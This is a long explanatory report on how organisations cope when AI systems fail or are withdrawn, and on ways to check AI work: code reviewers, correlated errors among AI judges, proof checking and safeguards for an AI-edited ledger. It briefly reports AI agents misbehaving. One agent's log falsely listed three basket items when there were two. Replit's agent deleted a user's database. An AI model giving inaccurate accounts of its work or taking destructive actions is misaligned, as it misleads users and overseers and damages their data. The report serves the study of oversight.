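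The study had only ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much work they lost. They also knew that the models would be back in four days, so they could safely put tasks off. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study may therefore have missed the people an outage would hurt most.

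Italian users lost access to ChatGPT when Italy banned it in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that among Italian GitHub users who belonged to an organisation, the chance of releasing new software fell by about 50% in the first two business days. It then recovered, and their total activity showed no systematic change. A later paper by the same researchers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced users briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The ban shows that programmers could go back to their old ways of working, but ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few people could have lost a skill by relying on it.

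### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A more recent ban removed one model but left its users with others. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching the model off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. The model came back on 1 July.

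*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before its suspension with 8,908 who had stayed with an older model, Opus 4.8. Among the Fable 5 users' pull requests (proposed code changes) that named a model, 82.3% named Fable 5 before the suspension and 74.6% named Opus 4.8 during it. The Fable 5 users opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

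The share of pull requests that developers merged into the project within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. After the model became available again, it appeared in only 26.9% of the developers' pull requests.

So these developers' output fell little when they lost the model. They had used it for only three days, hardly long enough to become dependent, and they still had a capable AI. Measuring output by merges also counts too much work as finished. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied. If the older model's mistakes were harder to notice, merge counts would not reveal them.

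### Removing Claude from the US government

The US government had to replace Claude earlier in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its models in military work.

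Some civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's tools or made plans to. FedScoop lists the Treasury and NASA among them. The State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Defense One (2026). Staff who had built their own versions on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them.

The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. A diplomat who asked StateChat about an election in late 2024 would be using the same chatbot as before, but the new model might have no information about the result. The department recorded the earlier cutoff in an internal document, and anyone who had not read it would have had to notice the change from the answers.

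Replacing Claude was harder for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and that the military was still using it in the war with Iran. A source close to Palantir, whose military software used Claude, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But operators would also have to change how they fed data into the system, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, and the Pentagon would have to certify the altered systems as secure.

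Estimates of how long the switch would take vary widely. People familiar with the dispute expected three months or more, while Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?* quotes the head of a security company who put recertification alone at 12 to 18 months. It also reports that some units went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor told Air Force Times that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some users were delaying the switch, hoping the dispute would end. These are early forecasts and complaints, some from people who didn't want to change, so they are a poor guide to how long or disruptive the switch will be.

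Hidden complexity explains only part of the difficulty of replacing Claude. The data connections that operators had built around it were one obstacle, but security certification slows any change to a classified system, with or without AI. The Pentagon had also weakened its position by relying on a single authorised model until recently.

### The outages of November 2026

Older systems can fail in ways that are just as hard to understand. In November 2026, a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft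 said its own did not stem from "AI / agents".

Microsoft's fault began with a July update to its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update made tasks on a server queue for a resource that only one task could use at a time. The queues were worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mainly tested the update on weaker machines with fewer cores, so nobody noticed the fault for more than three months.

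On 12 November, three things happened together, according to Microsoft (2026). Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams moved onto the email gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak. The servers should have coped, but the defect made some of them stop responding. Their traffic then moved to the others. If a share f of the servers is down and the same traffic spreads evenly over the rest, each remaining server carries

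1 / (1 − f)

times its usual load. Nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service, which would raise the load on the rest by about 16%. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and at that point each of the others would face five times its normal load. Servers that came back were overwhelmed again at once.

Microsoft normally rolls back a bad update, but this one was months old and the usual tools could not undo it quickly. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 on Friday, almost 24 hours. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also went down, so a customer who relied on it to work around the email failure would have lost both.

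Microsoft, which owned the system, made this change silently, and its own tests missed the fault. A small firm that lost its email could not have foreseen or repaired the fault, whether or not it used AI. Microsoft still employed people who could trace the fault through the code and write a fix. If AI interfaces leave fewer such people, a similar fault could last much longer.

AI may have played an indirect part in one of the other outages. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that after this patching some systems at the National Security Agency did "not come back up". If the patching caused the failure, AI had exposed old weaknesses faster than people could safely repair them, whether or not anyone was using an AI interface.

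### What sets the cost of leaving

The cost of losing an AI depends on how long the gap lasts and how hard it is to move to something else. Let t be the number of weeks before a replacement works, g the extra weekly cost of managing in the meantime, and m the one-off cost of moving. The total is

t × g + m

Suppose the charity's assistant shuts down for good. If the bookkeeper still knows the ledger, five extra hours a week at £20 an hour will cover the gap. If the bookkeeper has retired, the charity has to hire a temporary accountant. The cost of moving depends on whether the forty rules are in a file with a note on what each one does, or exist only in the old assistant's memory. With invented but plausible figures:

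| | Prepared charity | Unprepared charity |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until a replacement works (t) | 2 | 8 |
| Extra cost per week (g) | £100 | £600 |
| Cost of moving (m) | £500 | £3,000 |
| Total | £700 | £7,800 |

Retained skill mainly lowers g, readable records lower m, and a second supplier lowers t. The developers in Hua's study had almost no gap because they could select another model in the same tool, and their code was in ordinary files that any model could read. The Pentagon faced a much longer wait because it had to recertify the systems that used Claude before they could run on another model. For an outage of a few hours, m is zero and the charity can usually wait, unless the audit falls during the outage.

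A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic made both, so it would have been useless to an agency that had to drop all of the company's models. Two assistants from different companies may still depend on the same network provider, and neither will be much use if the accounting software is down.

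Preparation also costs money. If the charity has a 5% chance each year of losing its assistant for good, being prepared saves it an average of 0.05 × £7,100 = £355 a year. Paying the bookkeeper to do the figures by hand for two hours each month would cost £480 a year, which is too much for insurance alone, though it might also catch some wrong totals. A bank has far more to lose, and some laws require financial firms to have exit plans. The charity's cheapest preparation is to write down what each of the forty rules is for while someone still remembers, because a new bookkeeper or assistant would need those notes.

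## Can AI do the checking and the maintenance itself?

If nobody writes those notes in time, the charity could ask an AI to work out what the forty rules do. An AI can read them all in a minute, run each one on the ledger and list the payments it changes, while a contractor might need days. People have always depended on systems they could not read, and AI can read many more of them. If it can also find and repair the mistakes, it matters much less that the finance officer can't.

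AI also makes checking cheaper. Each check by the officer costs £15 and saves only £10 on average. If a second AI caught half of the errors, as she does, but cost 10p per answer, checking all 500 answers would cost £50 and save £5,000. At that price, even a mediocre checker is worth using, though about five errors would remain.

### Explaining and replacing old code

AI explanations can help people understand code, but how a tool presents them matters. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a study of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code an AI has just written. Programmers answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in their editor. Both groups had AI, so the study doesn't show that either tool is better than reading the code unaided. *Faster but Not Wiser* tested knowledge a maintainer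 needs, such as which function to look at when a form fails to reset, and found no detectable gain in understanding from Copilot.

According to the same review, another assistant, CodeAid, explained code accurately 95% of the time. At that rate, it would explain about two of the charity's forty rules wrongly, and the bookkeeper would not know which ones. An AI can also tell from the code what a rule does, but not always why it exists. For example, one rule might leave out hotel bills from Leeds because a donor pays for them separately. If nobody recorded that reason, the AI could not find it in the code.

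The charity may be able to replace the rules without understanding them. It could have an AI write a short new program, run the old rules and the new program on the last five years of payments, and look into every payment they treat differently. A bank could do the same with a COBOL program that still runs. This is a strong check because the old system supplies the expected answers. But it carries old mistakes into the new program, and it can't test a kind of payment that has never come up.

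AI can also write tests that people did not think of. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that used a language model to help strengthen the tests in a popular set of 500 programming tasks. People had already screened the original tests for fairness. The new tests rejected about 20% of leading AI agents' solutions that had passed the old ones. But some of the new tests were too narrow, and the project's researchers had to repair them for 53 of the tasks.

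### Faults that people missed for years

AI has a good record of finding security flaws in old software. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run code on almost any server using the language. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team says it found both flaws independently some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

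There are many similar cases. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a flaw in PHP, two missing lines of code, that had been there since 2005, although few websites meet the conditions for attacking it remotely. The Hacker News (2026) lists a 23-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD among OpenAI's finds. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that a security firm had the model examine WordPress's code, and it found a way to take over a site for about $25.

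AI is well suited to finding security flaws because a claimed flaw is easy to test. If the attack works, the flaw is real, however many false leads came first. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, and the finance officer would be relying on that kind of evidence, because she wants to know that nothing is wrong with her total. Calif said that no model can yet find every bug from a simple prompt, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Calif sells expertise, so it has an interest in saying this, but its account does suggest that these audits combined AI with people who knew the underlying system well.

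Finding flaws faster also creates work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that the maintainers of free software have more reports to sort through in the same limited time, so the programme has security engineers review the findings first. Attackers can move quickly too. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that security companies saw attempts to exploit the two PHP flaws before the fixes came out.

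### How much AI reviewers catch

A reviewer has to judge every change, including those with no fault in them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. The reviewers were not told what was wrong. The best two, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. People had missed all of these defects when the projects accepted the changes, so finding a third of them is a real help.

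Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, yet AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team judging it by its comments would have thought it was a good reviewer. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers but not decide by itself which changes to accept.

Shen and colleagues tested newer models on a different task. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to review, which AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' final count. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests, and an effort setting controlled how much work they did.

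| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low effort | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium effort | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high effort | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, high effort | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, high effort | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped, but every reviewer still let through at least 45% of the wrong changes. The researchers estimate that about 17% of the Django changes that pass the original tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed them all at medium effort, about 9% of those it accepted would be wrong. By the formula for when a check pays, this review is worth its price of 9.5 cents if a wrong change that gets through would cost more than about $1.08, not counting the time people spend on false alarms. So a team has good reason to use the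 reviewer, though very little to rely on it alone.

The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. The tests that exposed the wrong changes came from the official fixes, and a fix may do more than the problem report asked for. Shen and colleagues had an AI compare the tests with the reports. It judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the report did not require what the test checked, and it found a clear requirement in only six. Much of the disagreement between the reviewers and the tests was therefore about what the person who reported the problem wanted.

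Opus may also have memorized some of the official fixes during training. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced all of the relevant lines of the fix for 38 of 67 problems. Yet it accepted more of the wrong changes when memory seemed to determine its verdict (71%) than otherwise (46%), though the first group may have been harder. The charity's ledger isn't in any model's training data, so results on famous public projects may overstate or understate how well AI would do on it.

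An AI reviewer can also cause needless changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received comments from GitHub Copilot's code reviewer on five proposed changes that had no defects. Each model handled each change three times and edited the code in 12 of its 15 runs. Five changes is a small sample, but if an AI treats every comment as a reason to edit, two AIs maintaining the charity's rules could keep rewriting rules that already work.

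### When two checkers make the same mistake

Shen and colleagues had dropped three changes from their sample because of a bug in their own software. They later had all three Claude models review each change at all three effort settings. The models accepted the change in all 27 reviews, although two of the three changes were wrong. Using a different one of these models or a higher effort setting would not have caught the errors.

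Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss different errors at random, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. When both checkers miss a share p of errors, the share that gets past both is

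p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The researchers had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two checkers that each miss 10%, this gives:

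| Correlation between mistakes | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% |

A second checker is therefore still useful, but three or four times as many errors get through as the simple calculation predicts. Choosing the second model from another company made little difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher for models from different families. The models' accuracy mattered more, and the share of false statements that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair.

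However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Greater accuracy can still outweigh this correlation. If two checkers' miss rates each fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.26 to 0.5, the share of errors that both miss would fall from 3.3% to 2.6%. But that is a much smaller drop than the halved miss rate suggests, and agreement between the checkers would be weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

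Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. The nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Someone who looked again at every item on which the judges disagreed would have had to check the other 681 and would still have missed the 29.

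Kohli's test probably understates how well the models would do in most office work. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree. Many of the models were also old by late 2026. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges checked labels for products in online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any single judge. In Kohli's test, though, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

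A different kind of AI may not provide an independent opinion either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. People can also make the same mistakes as each other, as when the charity's trustees and finance officer all accepted £31,000.

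Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The officer could ask two models whether the travel total includes card payments, and separately whether it leaves them out. A model that says yes to both must be wrong once. If both models do this, she has found a shared error. But a model that wrongly says the card payments are included, and then consistently denies that they are left out, passes the test just as a correct model would. The more consistent a model is, the larger the share of its errors that the test misses. A bank statement is a better second check on the total than another model, because it comes from a source independent of the AI.

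### Repairing a system that is down

During an outage, an AI has to find the cause quickly among a mass of records. Budichenko's *AI Agents for Incident Response* cites a test on 335 real failures in which the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified the cause in only 11.34% of cases. It sounded just as confident when it was wrong. That model dates from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

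Google already lets AI handle some outages. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe agents that gather evidence within about two minutes of an alarm and others that propose or carry out repairs. The agents start with little freedom and gain more as they prove reliable. Google tests them every night on recent real incidents. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right one, including which version of the program to restore, so a suggestion to undo the last update without naming the version gets no credit.

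Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual repair skills artificially when people can no longer keep up with the systems. They want engineers instead to set limits for AI agents and judge how well the agents perform. Their argument is a serious reply to Bainbridge, who thought successful automation might need more investment in training operators. If agents repair faults faster than any person could, manual practice may be a poor use of an engineer's time.

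But Google's tests rely on engineers who know what the right repair was. When an incident ends, the system suggests what fixed it, and the engineer on call accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. These responses help to grade the agents. An engineer who has handled few incidents, or who accepts suggestions by habit, could approve a wrong suggestion and raise a bad agent's grade. Google has many experienced engineers to guard against this, but the charity has none and would have to rely on tests that others had run on other people's systems.

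### A check that needs no understanding

Mathematicians have a way to check an AI's work that doesn't rely on a second opinion. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Lean, a proof assistant based on traditional symbolic methods. It applies fixed rules of logic and does not use a language model. Here is a tiny Lean proof:

```
theorem same_total (rail hotels : Nat) :
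    rail + hotels = hotels + rail :=
  Nat.add_comm rail hotels
```

The first two lines state that adding any two whole numbers in either order gives the same total. The last line proves this by applying a fact from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the fact gives the stated result. If an AI had mistakenly cited the matching fact about multiplication, the kernel would have rejected the proof. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of major results that work the same way but have far more steps.

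Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be honest or careful. The kernel applies fixed rules and has no training data, so it doesn't share the errors that AI models may have in common. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is a small program that experts can inspect, and the same kernel checks every proof. They also need to make sure the proof has no gaps, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean can list any such gaps and any extra assumptions behind a result.

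People have already used the same method to build useful software, such as CompCert, the C compiler with a proof of correctness. Few programs have such proofs because writing them has traditionally taken experts a great deal of time. AI could make them quicker to write. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that AI has already sped up both finding proofs and translating them into languages like Lean. If an assistant could supply a proof with every rule it wrote for the ledger, the charity could be sure of some things about the rules without anyone reading them.

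### Proving the wrong thing

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Suppose the charity asks for a program that never counts a hotel bill twice, and the assistant supplies one with a flawless proof. A program that ignores hotel bills would also meet that requirement. The charity should have asked for each hotel bill to be counted exactly once, but the kernel can't detect a mistake in the requirement.

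The officer's question about travel costs has the same problem. An AI could prove that one query correctly totals the year's payments and that another correctly totals the cost of the year's trips, but somebody would still have to choose between £48,000 and £44,500. A proof about a program also doesn't cover the data it reads. If the supplier moves hotels to a new code, a program proven to add up every payment marked `travel` will still do that, but the total will be £12,000 too low.

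So somebody has to read the statement, but not the proof. This can save a great deal of reading, because one page of requirements may stand in for thousands of lines of code and proof. It works most easily in mathematics, where a famous problem usually has a precise statement that experts agreed on long before anyone solved it. Office software rarely starts with a precise statement of what it should do. Even the written problem reports in Shen and colleagues' study were often unclear about what was required.

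Tao thinks even a correct proof of the right statement isn't enough for mathematics. In an essay based on a July 2026 lecture, he asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics. He says mathematicians want a proof to be correct, but they also want to understand it, use its ideas and eventually teach it. These goals used to go together because whoever found a proof had to understand it, but AI can separate them. Tao reports that a website of open problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for many of them, no expert has yet offered to confirm the result. Some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to confirm the proofs themselves.

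An AI-written explanation may not close this gap. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas. He also worries that they could become too polished. An apology or an unusually careful passage in a human-written proof shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. An AI's guide to the forty rules might describe a rule that rounds pennies in the same tone as one that prevents double counting.

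Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it properly, even when a program like Lean has checked every step. That standard is sensible for a field whose purpose is understanding, but it would be too strict for a ledger. The charity wants correct accounts, and if a proof shows that every payment counts exactly once, nobody there needs to be able to give a talk on the proof.

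Staff at the charity need to understand more when its requirements change. Suppose a new donor agrees to pay for staff training, including hotels. Someone must decide whether a hotel bill for a conference now counts as travel or training, and what should happen to bills from before the agreement. The assistant can rewrite the rules and prove that they match whatever the charity decides. But to make those decisions, someone at the charity has to know what each category is for and notice when a requirement leaves something out. This is far less to learn than forty rules, but a finance officer who has only asked for totals may not have learned it.

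## Which safeguards work, and what does the law require?

Researchers have run many trials of ways to make people check an AI's answers more carefully, but there is far less evidence on how to keep people able to repair a system they rarely work on. The main protections against damage, such as backups and totals that must agree, come from accounting and computing and are much older than AI assistants. Fixed model versions and repeated test questions help people notice changes the provider makes, but they don't make people check individual answers more carefully.

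### Committing to an answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose something to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. The three forcing versions made people give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

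| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they would still have done better with no AI on the meals where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also followed correct suggestions less often. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing.

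Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it had the same effects on the charity's finance officer, whose assistant gets 2% of questions wrong. In 100 questions, it would prevent about 0.4 errors (2 × 0.19) and cause about 5 (98 × 0.05). The 5% loss is a rough estimate, and the effects were measured on decisions about meals, not accounts. Still, an officer with a good assistant should probably reserve forcing for the figures that matter most.

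She would also have to write down the right thing beforehand. If she had estimated £30,000 for staff travel, the assistant's wrong answer of £31,000 would have reassured her. A list of what the total should include, such as expense claims, bank cards and one branch's "field costs", would have given her a reason to ask about the cards.

Forcing takes time and loses some goodwill. A 30-second wait before each of 500 answers adds up to just over four hours. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. A company that sells an assistant on its speed has little reason to add a delay.

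Other results are mixed. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive effects. It lists displays of the AI's uncertainty and two common types of explanation as having no effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

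AI agents often show users a plan before they start work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions meant to make users think critically about such plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some said what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

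People who considered the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than people who got the what-if questions, but not significantly better than people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the people who considered assumptions were less accurate than those who got no questions. The adjustment also reversed which drafts people judged more accurately, so that they seem more accurate on drafts with errors. This suggests the researchers miscoded the data. Until someone resolves this, the trial gives no clear reason to add either type of question.

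### Making errors easier to see

A safeguard can also make AI output easier to check instead of forcing people to check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

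The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving the suggestion alone, because people had to trace every step themselves. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

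This fits the formula for when checking is worthwhile, since people checked more when it was easier or earned them more. But the mazes were an easy case, because every wrong suggestion came with a visibly wrong explanation. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong total. In the document study described earlier, such explanations made people less likely to detect errors.

An interface can still make some mistakes in a ledger as visible as a path through a wall. Suppose the assistant always splits the travel total by source:

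| Source | Travel cost |
|---|---|
| Expense claims | £31,000 |
| Bank cards | £0 |
| Field costs | £0 |

The officer knows that staff use bank cards, so she should stop when she sees the zero. She can spot it without knowing SQL, whereas the full query would be more like the written directions through the maze. For this to work, ordinary code has to fill in the table from a fixed list of sources, because if the assistant chose the rows, it could leave out the cards here as well.

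Interfaces can also put the evidence next to the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with two source documents that people could open on the same page. 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10–28% followed links to sources in earlier studies.

Participants still accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts, along with 73% of its right ones. Everyone could open the documents, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants also had little else to do and spent about half an hour on the session. Checking the evidence for 500 answers would take the officer almost 17 hours, even at two minutes each.

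Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict, so some people may have skipped a document they did not need.

### Watching an agent work

Agents usually list their steps as they go, but the list can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked an agent to order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the basket had three items, and the person believed it, but there were only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People working with it ended up with the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

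Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who say the usual list of steps creates "an illusion of accountability", then built a display that sets out what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who used the old display were. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is worrying.

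An agent can instead stop and wait for the user. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested an Excel agent that pauses at steps that change data or formulas, or that affect later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can correct that step alone and can go back to the earlier version.

Sixteen people tried this agent and an ordinary one. They met about as many of the task's requirements with either (53% and 50%), and noticed slightly more problems when using the one that paused (2.1 per session, compared with 1.8). The difference was clearer in their explanations of what the agent had done, which averaged 4.4 relevant points with the agent that paused and 2.9 with the ordinary one (p = 0.015).

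Pausing may therefore improve understanding more than accuracy, and that understanding would still help someone who has to repair the spreadsheet later. But nobody tested the participants weeks afterwards. One participant also trusted the new agent more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

### Protecting the ledger from damage

Suppose an officer asks an AI assistant to tidy the categories in a ledger of 400 payments totalling £48,000. The assistant also drops three payments worth £515 and moves the date of a fourth from 28 March to 28 April. Even an attentive officer won't compare 400 payments by eye every time the assistant edits the ledger, but a computer can make that comparison after each edit.

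A reconciliation compares two figures that ought to agree. Before the edit there were 400 payments totalling £48,000, and afterwards there are 397 totalling £47,485, so she knows some payments are missing. But the changed date doesn't affect either figure, even though it moves a payment into the next financial year. If the assistant had added £100 to one payment and taken £100 off another, both figures would also have stayed the same.

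A change-by-change comparison, which programmers call a diff, finds both kinds of error. If every payment has a permanent number, the bookkeeper can save this query:

```
SELECT b.id, b.paid_on, a.paid_on, b.amount, a.amount
FROM ledger_before AS b
LEFT JOIN ledger_after AS a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE a.amount IS DISTINCT FROM b.amount
   OR a.paid_on IS DISTINCT FROM b.paid_on;
```

The comparison matches each payment in the old ledger with the same payment in the new one, and lists those that are missing or have a different amount or date. Here it would return four rows. Comparing the number of payments in each ledger would show whether the assistant had added any. The database runs both checks without a language model, and they work as well after the twentieth edit as after the first.

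The query ignores changes of category, because the assistant was supposed to make those. If the assistant moved a train ticket into "catering", someone would have to catch the mistake by reading a list of the changed categories. The comparison also can't find a payment that was missing from the start, so the officer needs a record from outside the ledger, such as the bank statement, to find it.

She also needs a copy of the old ledger that the assistant can't alter. Backups let Jason Lemkin recover his database after Replit's agent deleted it, but corruption can go unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. If the charity keeps copies for three months and the auditor finds the damage after eight months, every remaining copy contains it. The charity should keep a year-end copy at least until the audit is over.

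Limited permissions can prevent some of the damage. If the assistant's account can read the whole ledger but change only the category column, it can't delete a payment or alter a date. Amazon's Kiro had the broader access of the engineer using it. Limited permissions can also reduce approval fatigue, because the assistant needs to ask only about the few actions its account doesn't allow.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar limits for agents in general. They also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all its changes, so people can judge related changes together. These are proposals, and a long list of changes can be as tiring to read as a long series of requests.

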